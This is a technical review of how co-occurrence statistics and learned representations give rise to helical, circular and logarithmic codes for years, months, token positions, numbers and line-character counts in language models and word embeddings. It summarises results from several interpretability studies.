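The same equation appeared earlier in statistics, where Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) used it in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* to explain a plot of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. The plot was based on how often each pair voted differently in 2005, and it showed two horseshoes, one for each party. Their model spaces each party's members evenly along a line, and similarity decays exponentially with distance. The line's length and the decay length are both 1, which corresponds to s = 2 here, and they found k = 1.84 and 3.20 for the leading pair. They note that horseshoes appear in hundreds of data sets, from archaeology to ecology, and that the plain distance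 |x − y| gives similar components. So a horseshoe in a plot of activation vectors is evidence that the values are in order, but it does little to identify the exact kernel.

### Locally a Wiener spiral

The following comparison is a consequence of the fitted kernel and not something that anyone has measured. For the exponential kernel,

F(t)² = 2(1 − e^(−t/s)),

which is close to 2t/s when t is much smaller than s. A squared distance proportional to the difference is the defining property of the Wiener spiral, so over short intervals the predicted code for years is nearly a piece of that spiral.

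| Years apart (decay length 50) | F(t)² | 2t/s | Angle between successive chords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0396 | 0.04 | 90.6° |
| 10 | 0.363 | 0.4 | 95.2° |
| 50 | 1.264 | 2 | 108.4° |
| 200 | 1.963 | 8 | 119.4° |

Each year's step is almost perpendicular to the last, as in the count code that takes every step in a new direction. The distances level off beyond the decay length, whereas on the Wiener spiral they keep growing. If the decay length is much longer than the range, the distances don't level off within that range. The conditions for k then reduce to k = π/2, π, 3π/2 and so on, which are the wavenumbers of the spiral's arc.

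The spiral's roughness also makes the components' variances fall slowly. For large k, the variance λ of the kth component is about 2/(sk²). In the example, the first six components account for 80 per cent of the variation, but it takes 13 to reach 90 per cent and about 130 to reach 99 per cent. A smooth kernel such as the Gaussian would need far fewer.

Text can't confirm this roughness below one year, because years are whole numbers and the entries for difference 0 do not fit the kernel.

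### Tests on months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs up to 16 words apart in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They fitted the decay length to the counts. They compared the predicted components with word embeddings trained on the same text and with activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, for prompts such as "In the year 1776".

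Plotting any two principal components of the word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure made by plotting one sine wave against another. The frequencies and relative amplitudes of the waves match the predictions. The curves have kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has unusually many articles about the wars, so those years are not interchangeable with others and the symmetry fails slightly there.

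Gemma's vectors for years have the predicted overall shape, but Gemma tokenizes numbers digit by digit, and years that share their last digit or last two digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have unusually similar vectors. Word co-occurrence doesn't predict this similarity. The similarity doesn't by itself break translation symmetry, though, because it also depends on the difference between the years.

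The word embedding for "May" is out of place among the months because "may" is also a verb. Gemma's vector for "May" is also distorted when the prompt is only that word. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer and the vectors for the months come closer to forming a circle.

Karkada and colleagues extend the theory to two dimensions using the 48 contiguous US states. They assume that co-occurrence decays exponentially with the distance between the states' centres, with a decay length chosen by eye. Because the states are unevenly spaced, the components have to be computed numerically. The leading components vary slowly across the map, both in the calculation and in the models. In Gemma, they had to leave out the first component, which separates two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

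Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month analysis on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, 17 million words. Replacing each entry of the month matrix with the average for its interval accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in the entries (R² = 0.87). After rotation to the best fit, the predicted and actual month vectors have an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels are shuffled. This analysis kept only the 3,129 of 19,115 occurrences of "may" that looked like the month. With all of them, the cosine is 0.90.

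The months only approximate a screw line. Under perfect symmetry, the two annual components would have equal eigenvalues, but theirs are 2.17 and 1.59, so the annual loop is roughly an ellipse, with one axis 17 per cent longer than the other. The axes of the half-yearly loop differ by 8 per cent. The test is less demanding than a cosine of 0.96 suggests, because the embeddings and the prediction come from the same matrix. It measures how symmetric the counts are, but not whether a neural network learns the corresponding vectors.

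Storan and colleagues also extend the theory to other symmetry groups, with examples from the chords in Bach's chorales and the positions of stars on the celestial sphere.

There is some evidence that models use such curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When they moved an activation vector gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

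### Reading off a date

A curved code still allows a linear readout, which approximates the position x by a weighted sum of the first r principal components. For a cyclic range the components are sines and cosines, so the best weighted sum is the Fourier series of x, cut off after r terms. Its squared error is about 1.2/r times the variance of x. Karkada and colleagues prove that in D dimensions the squared error falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D), provided that slower waves always have larger amplitudes.

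They tested the law on word embeddings for 120 years of the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, fitting the weights on 60 of them. The error on those 60 fell at the predicted rate until r approached 60, when a perfect fit becomes possible for any vectors.

However, their proof is for a cyclic range, where the error falls slowly because x jumps back to its starting value at the end of each cycle. An open range has no such jump, and for an exact exponential kernel the squared error falls roughly as 1/r³. In the 200-year example, the first component accounts for 92 per cent of the variance of the date, and the first three for 98 per cent. The error falls more slowly in the real embeddings, perhaps because they contain more noise, or more information unrelated to dates, than the formula assumes.

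### Removing every pair of months

The shape does not come only from the counts of month pairs. Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M between two months to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the whole vocabulary. The months still lay on a loop in the right order, and their inner products were close to the original entries.

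Words other than the month names also carry information about the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A matrix of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the loop, even with the month pairs removed. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not work as substitutes for the seasonal words.

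A simple model explains why. Let t be the time of year that a passage is about, and let word i be most frequent at time t_i:

P(i | t) = P_i[1 + g(t − t_i)],

where g averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once t is given, averaging over t yields

P_ij = P_iP_j[1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K(d) is the average of g(u)g(u + d) over the year. Translation symmetry is now a result instead of an assumption, and it holds for all seasonal words, not just the months.

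The eigenvalues for the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The experiment sets a 12 by 12 block of entries to zero, each at most 2 in size, so no eigenvalue can shift by more than 24. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the zeros exactly and the loop would disappear. Fewer dimensions force them to keep only the patterns that many words share.

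### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from distances between concepts instead of word counts. They scale all vectors to length 1 and assume that for nearby values the inner product is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases at 0. The squared chord is then

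2(1 − g(d²)) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Short chords are therefore proportional to d, and adding them up shows that the length along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times the distance between the values.

The exponential kernel violates this assumption. As a function of d², it is exp(−√(d²)/s), which has infinite slope at 0, and the corresponding curve has infinite length. Data with fine enough steps would show the difference. In the 200-year example, the chords between successive years add up to 39.8, but those between successive decades add up to 12.0. On a smooth curve that bends little within a decade, the two totals would be nearly equal.

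Modell and colleagues linked each vector to its nearest neighbours, estimated lengths from the shortest paths through the links, and checked whether these lengths were proportional to the differences between the values. This test can't distinguish the two theories, because equal steps also add up proportionally on a rough curve. It also can't establish that a code is a screw line, because it doesn't measure the chords.

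After projection onto the first few principal components, the lengths for the 365 dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Without the projection, the fit was usually poor. The evidence was weaker for colours arranged by hue.

GPT-2's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 failed the test. They were in almost perfect chronological order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year by log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. The code is therefore not a screw line in the year, although it could be close to one in the logarithm.

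### Where the theory stops

The simplest version of the theory assumes that M is positive, but this is false for real text. In the Wikipedia matrix, about as many eigenvalues are negative as positive. The seasonal model shows how negative eigenvalues can arise. If the frequency of every word rises and falls by half over the year in a simple wave, then K(d) = 0.125 cos(2πd), with d in years. This kernel is positive, but M contains roughly log(1 + K), and the logarithm adds a half-yearly wave with a negative coefficient, −0.004.

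The inner products within one set of embeddings cannot form a matrix with negative eigenvalues. In word2vec, which learns two vectors for each word, the inner products within one set correspond to M with its negative eigenvalues made positive. Karkada and colleagues show that the sine and cosine geometry remains if the positive and negative parts of M are each translation-symmetric, as they approximately are for months and years. The absolute sizes of the components change, however, and the theory usually predicts them incorrectly.

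Applying the theory to language models rests on observation, not proof. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives one reason for caution. It compares linear networks with networks that set negative values to zero, both trained to compress artificial data with correlations like those of the months. The two kinds learn similar inner products with two or three dimensions, but with more, such as eight, the nonlinear networks depart from the linear solution.

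In a transformer, the vectors also change from layer to layer. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted each word's average vector at every layer from the average attention between words. The method worked for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and it predicted the vectors better than a version built from co-occurrence counts. Average attention is strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which Adler and colleagues suggest is why the counts still influence the geometry so much.

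The co-occurrence matrix M does not cover quantities that the network computes for itself. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break, but this count is not a word in the text, so M has no row for a count of 41. The code for the count could still be a screw line, for instance if the network advanced every count by the same rigid motion, but the explanation would have to come from how the network computes the count.

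## Position, number and character-count codes measured in language models

For any learned code, we can ask which frequencies it contains, how many dimensions it needs, whether the distance between two values' codes depends only on the difference between the values, and whether the same linear map takes each value's code to the next. Researchers have measured the codes for token positions, whole numbers and character counts in enough detail to answer these questions at least partly.

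### Position vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position. The smallest version has 1,024 of these vectors, each with 768 numbers. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) shows that they form a helix when plotted along their three leading principal components, although nothing in the model's design imposes this shape.

A reader's comment, *The helix is already pretty long, so maybe layernorm is responsible?*, suggests a reason for the helical shape. If attention is to look back a fixed number of tokens from any position, a shift in position should act on the code as a rigid motion. A straight line would allow this but takes up a lot of room. In a bounded region, the line has to curl into a screw line to keep positions well apart.

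Layer normalisation makes a straight line even less suitable, because it rescales each vector to a standard length before a layer uses it. Suppose a line passes 100 units from the origin at its nearest point. After rescaling, that point and the point 100 units along the line from it are 45° apart, but the points 900 and 1,000 units along are only 0.6° apart.

The lengths of the vectors are consistent with a bounded curve. Gibson (2025) found that, in three sizes of GPT-2, the lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. The lengths would be constant on a bounded screw line centred at the origin, so the early positions do not fit such a line.

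A helix that climbs steadily in three dimensions can't have vectors of constant length, because its ends are further from the centre than its middle. The full code may therefore have at least one more dimension. For example, a code could combine two circles of equal radius in perpendicular planes, one fast and one so slow that it makes only half a turn over the whole range. All its vectors would have the same length. The three leading components would contain the fast circle and the long direction of the half-turn, which together look like a helix. The fourth would hold only 6 per cent of the variation, so it would be easy to overlook.

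Some other models with learned position vectors lack this structure. Among Meta's OPT models, the version with 350 million parameters has periodic similarities like GPT-2's, but the 125-million version and the larger ones do not.

GPT-2 small does not seem to use its helix to find the previous token, although a sliding motion along the helix would let an attention head do this. Experiments that averaged the model's position vectors in groups of five or ten, so that neighbouring positions within each group had the same vector, are evidence against this mechanism.

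*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) found another helix in a transformer that uses the fixed sinusoidal encoding in 128 dimensions. Averaging the vectors at each position over 1,000 random sentences removed most of the content and left the position code, which had only three dominant dimensions after the encoder. The paper argues that the drop from 128 to three makes translation invariance easier to capture. But invariance does not depend on the number of dimensions. The original sinusoidal code is exactly invariant in all 128 dimensions, while a parabola is not invariant even though it needs only two.

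### Numbers on a line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, each of which is a single token. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the vectors for these numbers is close to a straight line. A Fourier transform over the numbers 0 to 360 has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because that component is large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their model of the vector for the number a is

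C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)),

with the matrix C chosen by linear regression. There are nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each of the four periods. At whole numbers only eight of them matter, because sin(πa) is then always zero.

They tested whether the models use this structure by running a model on a problem such as 12 + 30 and replacing its vector for 12 with the fitted vector for another number, such as 45. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the new answer, 75. A logit is the score from which the model computes a token's probability. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J. The principal-component and polynomial fits both have nine terms.

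| Task | Actual vector | Line and circles | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

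For addition, the fitted vectors have 86 per cent of the effect of the real ones. They do better than the first nine principal components, even though those capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can. The radii of the circles grow roughly with the period, so principal components can miss the small, short-period circles that encode the last digit. On three of the other tasks the principal components do better, so the number code must contain something besides the line and these four circles.

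Several checks support the result for addition. Removing the fitted directions damages GPT-J's answers about as much as removing the whole vector. The fit works on numbers left out of the regression, and it fails if the numbers are shuffled. When a circle of period 100 is fitted to all numbers that do not end in 3, the vector for 93 falls between those for 89 and 95.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit the geometry. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 per cent are 10 too low and 28 per cent are 10 too high. Numbers 10 apart share the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the slow circle and the line separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the step that reads out the answer, not to failures to carry a digit.

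A line fitted to the first 50 principal components had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the line alone would be a poor basis for addition. Adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J.

If the fitted curve is a screw line, its directions should be perpendicular. Most of them are, but the line and the sine with period 100 point in similar directions. The choice of period may explain this. Suppose the slowest circle had period 200, so that the numbers 0 to 99 covered half a turn. One coordinate would then follow a gentle S-shape from one end of the half-turn to the other. A straight line plus a sine of period 100 matches this coordinate to within 0.02 per cent of its variance, so both fitted terms would lie along a single direction even though the code was an exact screw arc.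 Fitting other slow periods would show whether this is the explanation.

The code is clearly not a single screw line over a range that extends past 99. GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers have a separate code. Within 0 to 99, the distance between the representations of two numbers has a strong period of 10 and grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not report whether the representations of all pairs with the same difference are equally far apart.

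They also did not test whether one matrix advances every number. Subtracting 23 would need only one rigid motion, but in a + b the size of the shift varies too, so the network has to combine two codes. On each circle it could use

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Computing the code for a + b from the codes for a and b requires products, which no fixed linear map can compute. In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the code for the sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation.

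### When a Fourier peak is not a circle

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are not enough to show that a model has such circles. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found these peaks in every system they examined, including word embeddings and even a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. They then tested whether a linear classifier could use a number's embedding to recover its remainder after division by T. They proved that this requires some Fourier power at period T or one of its harmonics, but that no amount of power guarantees it.

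Their proof places the numbers on a line by the rule

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. Take T = 10, A = 1 and B = 12. The numbers then sit at 0, 1, …, 9, then at 12, 13, …, 21, and so on. This is the same as 1.2n − 0.2(n mod 10), a steady climb plus a sawtooth that repeats every ten numbers, so the spectrum has peaks at period 10 and its harmonics. But the last digits still follow one another along the line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, and for 1,000 numbers it is right at most 10.9 per cent of the time.

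If a code is an exact screw line with a circle of period 10, a linear classifier can read the last digit however small the circle is. The circle lies in a plane perpendicular to all the other motions, and projecting onto that plane sends the numbers to the ten corners of a regular decagon, which a linear classifier can separate. If a code's Fourier spectrum has a peak at period 10 but the last digit is unreadable, either the motions are not perpendicular or the noise is too large relative to the circle. The spectrum can't be used to tell these cases from a clean circle because it adds up the power over all directions.

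Fu and colleagues trained networks with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of text. They scored the classifier on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). All the systems in the table have clear Fourier peaks.

| System and training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85 |
| Transformer, numbers unable to interact with one another | 45 |
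| Transformer, context of only two tokens | 41 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped in from other documents | 29 |
| Transformer, numbers drawn at random with their usual frequencies | about 0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, ordinary text | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network, ordinary text | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections, ordinary text | 39 |
| word2vec, ordinary text | 29 |

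When the numbers are drawn at random, only their frequencies remain. These frequencies have a period of 10, so an embedding that records how common each number is will have the peaks without encoding the last digit separately. The other rows show that whether the digit can be read from the embedding depends on the text around the number, which agrees with the role of co-occurrence in Karkada and colleagues' theory. The network matters too, since the LSTM and the transformer gave different results on the same text.

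The same test on eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, gave nearly perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Scores for other moduli varied by model. GPT-2 was at chance for 3, 7 and 9. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 for 3 but was at chance for 7, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.8, 84.4 and 92.0 for 3, 7 and 9. A line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 contain no component of period 3 or 7, so the number codes of Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 must have other frequencies too.

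Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. With nine-digit numbers split into three-digit tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and the networks learned readable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. A projection onto a single plane recovered the last digit for 84 per cent of held-out numbers, compared with 11 per cent, close to chance, when sums fit into one token. In base 15, the readable remainders were modulo 3, 5 and 15, so the frequencies depend on the base in which numbers are written. In base 16, remainders could be read only at chance accuracy. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not the product of two smaller factors that share no divisor greater than 1.

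### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose to line widths from 15 to 150 characters and studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the line breaks. To predict a break, the model must compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word.

A linear readout after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the code is far from a straight line. Six principal components account for 95 per cent of the variation in the 150 mean vectors. The curve through these vectors looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

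Removing these six dimensions from Claude 3.5 Haiku substantially harms its predictions only when the next token is a line break. In one prompt with 50-character lines, the text had reached character 42 and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the mean vector for 42 with the mean vector for another count, and doing so in only these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

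They also fitted sines and cosines to the curve. For any number of components, these explained at most 10 per cent less of the variation than principal components, which explain the most possible. With six components, the sines and cosines explained at least about 85 per cent. As two counts move apart, the similarity between them falls below zero and then rises again, as one expects when a few frequencies approximate a narrow peak.

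The estimate of 2WT + 1 dimensions implies that a six-dimensional code for 150 counts has a shortest period of about 60 characters, or 50 if the average that principal component analysis removes is counted as a seventh dimension. These periods are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the code uses every frequency up to its highest. A code that skips some frequencies must contain a shorter period.

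Averaging over tokens to get the mean vectors could also hide short-period circles like those in the number codes. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count, and attribute the classifiers' root-mean-square error of about 5 characters partly to noise in the code itself. If the model's own count has normally distributed errors of this size, averaging shrinks a circle with period 50 to 82 per cent of its radius, one with period 20 to 29 per cent, and one with period 10 to less than 1 per cent.

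For the same reason, the 95 per cent figure does not determine the type of screw line. Six components account for 91 per cent of the variation on an arc of the Wiener spiral, and about 98 per cent after the same blurring.

Attention heads provide the evidence for a linear map that moves along the curve. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve, and some heads compare this width with the current character count. Before a head applies its query and key matrices, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine of at most about 0.25, and equal values match best. Afterwards, the best cosine is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads give a finer estimate of the characters remaining.

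This result is nontrivial because a linear map in about six dimensions has little freedom to fit 150 counts. Gurnee and colleagues point out that no linear map slides a generic winding curve along itself. In their simulation, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their neighbours and repelled all the others. The points formed a rippled curve much like the measured one, but it had no such map. The heads' success is therefore better evidence for a screw-like code than the curve's plotted shape. It does not show that the map preserves lengths, because a head only has to match directions.

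The invariance is not exact, because the ten features that Gurnee and colleagues found along the curve respond to wider ranges of counts at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues note that their sines and cosines do not capture this dilation.

The way the model computes the count does not guarantee invariance either. Several attention heads in layer 0 estimate the count afresh at each token, rather than using the sliding motion to add the token's length to the previous count. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends to the last line break and its output favours counts from 5 to 20. Later it spreads its attention over recent tokens and favours a count near 40, corrected if those tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies along an almost straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and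 eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. From layer 0 to layer 3 the similarity between counts becomes more sharply peaked, so the higher frequencies gain weight.

### The character count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study with public-weight models, using 1,000 documents wrapped to 150 characters per line. GPT-2 XL predicted line breaks correctly in 19.7 per cent of cases and the smaller Pythia-410m in 63.8 per cent. T-Tech attributes the gap to differences in training data.

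For the layer with the clearest count, T-Tech computed the angle of each mean vector in the plane of the first two principal components and fitted a constant rate of rotation to these angles. It also reported the average rotation per character, which is given as a period in the last column of the table.

| Model | R² of linear readout | Share of first three components | Fitted period | Period from average rotation |
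|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 97.1% | 154.7 | 186 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 95.3% | 154.2 | 189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 93.9% | 155.1 | 205 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 177.1 | 198 |

On a circle with steady rotation, the two periods would agree. Here the fitted period is shorter, so the angle changes faster in the middle of the line than at its ends. The first two components of a Wiener spiral arc behave the same way. Over 150 counts they would give periods of about 184 and 232, although the spiral has no preferred frequency. T-Tech notes that the fitted periods match the length of the lines, and they may just reflect that length. Wrapping the text to 100 characters would help settle this, because the periods would shrink with the line if they came from the range but stay the same if the frequency were real.

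In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, three components account for at least as much of the variation as six do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two studies used different line widths and layers, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Llama and Qwen have simpler codes. T-Tech did not intervene on the vectors, so its results show where the count is readable but not whether the models use it.

### Other ordered quantities and the start of the code

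Some ordered quantities have no such curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and numeric magnitude in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves where the model can compute the value from the token itself. Where the model has to combine information from several positions or infer the value from meaning, the codes had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, because the model computes it from many tokens and it still lies on a clean curve.

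Bassi and Tomar also looked for attention heads that shift the codes. For indentation, the effect of Qwen3-4B's heads was 4 to 10 times as strong as that of the Gemma models' heads, and Qwen3-4B's heads kept the values largely in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77. For numeric magnitude, the correlation was at most 0.23. Sliding the codes would preserve the order of the values, so the heads that act on numeric magnitude do not slide them. Interventions showed that the models use the relevant dimensions in all these settings.

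Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, tracked how a count curve formed in a small transformer as it learned to break lines at one fixed width. The curve emerged fairly abruptly, at the same time as the model began to break lines accurately. Removing the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve approached its final shape. In the language models that Fu and colleagues studied, by contrast, the Fourier peaks in the number codes and the readability of remainders both grew smoothly from the start.

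### Predictions that hold, fail or remain open

| Prediction for a screw line | Positions in GPT-2 | Numbers | Character counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few sinusoids describe the code | Plausible from plots | Largely, but four periods are not enough | Holds approximately |
| Few dimensions | Three leading components | Eight for the fitted curve, more in total | About six in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Distance depends only on the difference | Fails for early positions | Fails across 100, open below it | Fails because of dilation |
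| One linear map advances every value | Open | Open | Holds approximately in attention |
| The map preserves lengths | Open | Open | Open |

Low dimensionality is weak evidence, since many smooth curves over a limited range would also have it. The shifting heads are stronger evidence, but so far only for counts.

No one seems to have checked whether a map that advances a learned code preserves lengths, although the mean vectors researchers already have would be enough to do so. For numbers below 100, computing the squared distances between all pairs would also show how much the distance varies among pairs with the same difference.

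## Codes in which equal differences are not equally far apart

On a screw line, the codes for 10 and 20 are as far apart as those for 110 and 120. Many learned codes instead distinguish small values more finely than large ones, a pattern called dilation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, both the features that track the character count and the classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to recognise each count show this pattern.

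The strength of the effect is hard to judge. One feature responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both ranges are about 20 wide. If width grew in proportion to the count, the second range would be about 24 wide, and these figures are too rough to rule that out. The widening might also come from errors in the model's count. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the count largely from the number of tokens and their typical length, so its errors probably grow along the line. If they do, even a code that is an exact screw line in the model's estimate would look dilated when plotted against the true count.

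The attention heads that detect the end of a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku are evidence against strong dilation. On a screw line in the logarithm of the count, a rigid motion multiplies the count instead of adding to it. A head that matched count 45 with width 50 would therefore also match 135 with 150, when 15 characters remain instead of 5. The heads work at any line width, which fits a code in the count itself better than a code in its logarithm.

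### How language models space numbers

The evidence for logarithmic spacing is stronger for whole numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, averaged over five sentences. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences in logarithm explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, while plain differences explained 14 to 32 per cent. Logarithms also fit better at every layer examined in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, though in Qwen they explained at most about 54 per cent outside the final layer.

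These percentages assume that distance grows linearly with the difference, which is rarely true of a screw line. Cacioli's rank correlations are more useful because they depend only on whether larger differences go with larger distances. In Llama they were 0.93 to 0.96 for differences in logarithm and 0.51 to 0.69 for plain differences. This counts against any screw line in the number itself on which distance always increases with the difference, but Cacioli notes that other smooth compressions would give correlations similar to the logarithm's.

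The choice of numbers also makes part of the code hard to detect. Of the 16 numbers above 10, the number 15 is the only one that isn't a multiple of 10, so circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 contribute almost nothing to the distances between them. Cacioli found no sign that such circles were needed, but this sample could hardly have revealed such a need.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten and projected their vectors onto one direction. They then estimated the factor by which the step from one group to the next grows. This factor would be 1 for logarithmic spacing and 10 for even spacing.

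| Model | First principal component | Direction fitted to predict the number |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The two columns disagree because the second method looks for a direction along which the numbers are evenly spaced. A curved code can be nearly evenly spaced along one direction and nearly logarithmically spaced along another. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes to recover the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B, with an R² above 0.998 on one data set. For the same reason, this result is little evidence about distances.

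The first column has problems too. Llama 3.1 8B's numbers were only weakly ordered along the first component, with a rank correlation of 0.41. In Pythia, random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers gave a factor of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers did, so the length of the written number may explain some of the compression.

The written form matters in other ways. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli tested six models and found that numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 are further apart than logarithmic spacing predicts. The effect was absent at 15 and very small at 150. Llama 3 has the extra gap at 10 even though it encodes 9 and 10 as single tokens. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), researchers asked six language models how similar pairs of numbers up to 999 are. The answers fitted a mixture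 of logarithmic distance and edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. Going from 108 to 109 takes one change, from 109 to 110 two, and from 199 to 200 three. No smooth respacing of the numbers can reproduce these jumps.

One proposed reason for logarithmic spacing is that a system with limited capacity should give more room to the values that occur most often. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n^(−0.77). If spacing were proportional to frequency, positions would grow as n^0.23, and the step from 100 to 1,000 would be 2.8 times the step from 1 to 10. Cacioli's fitted exponent was 0.01 rather than 0.23, which makes the two steps nearly equal. Frequency alone would therefore explain some compression, but less than Cacioli found.

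The logarithmic pattern may also have little effect on what the models do. When Cacioli shifted Llama's vectors along the direction for magnitude at layer 5, the model's comparisons of quantities changed about four times as much as with random shifts. At layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

### Lamperti's transformation

A code that is not a screw line in n may still be one in another variable φ(n). This requires a single increasing function φ and a single screw function F such that the distance between the codes for m and n is F(φ(m) − φ(n)) for every pair. For example, a point moving at varying speed around a circle traces a screw line in the angle but not in time.

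The Wiener spiral gives the cleanest case with logarithms. Once we scale its vectors to length 1, the similarity of x(s) and x(t) for s ≤ t is the cosine found earlier,

√(s/t) = exp(−½(log t − log s)).

It depends only on the difference of the logarithms, so the scaled vectors lie on a bounded screw line with parameter log t and the exponential kernel.

| Counts | Difference | Ratio | Similarity after scaling |
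|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.707 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 2 | 0.707 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.953 |

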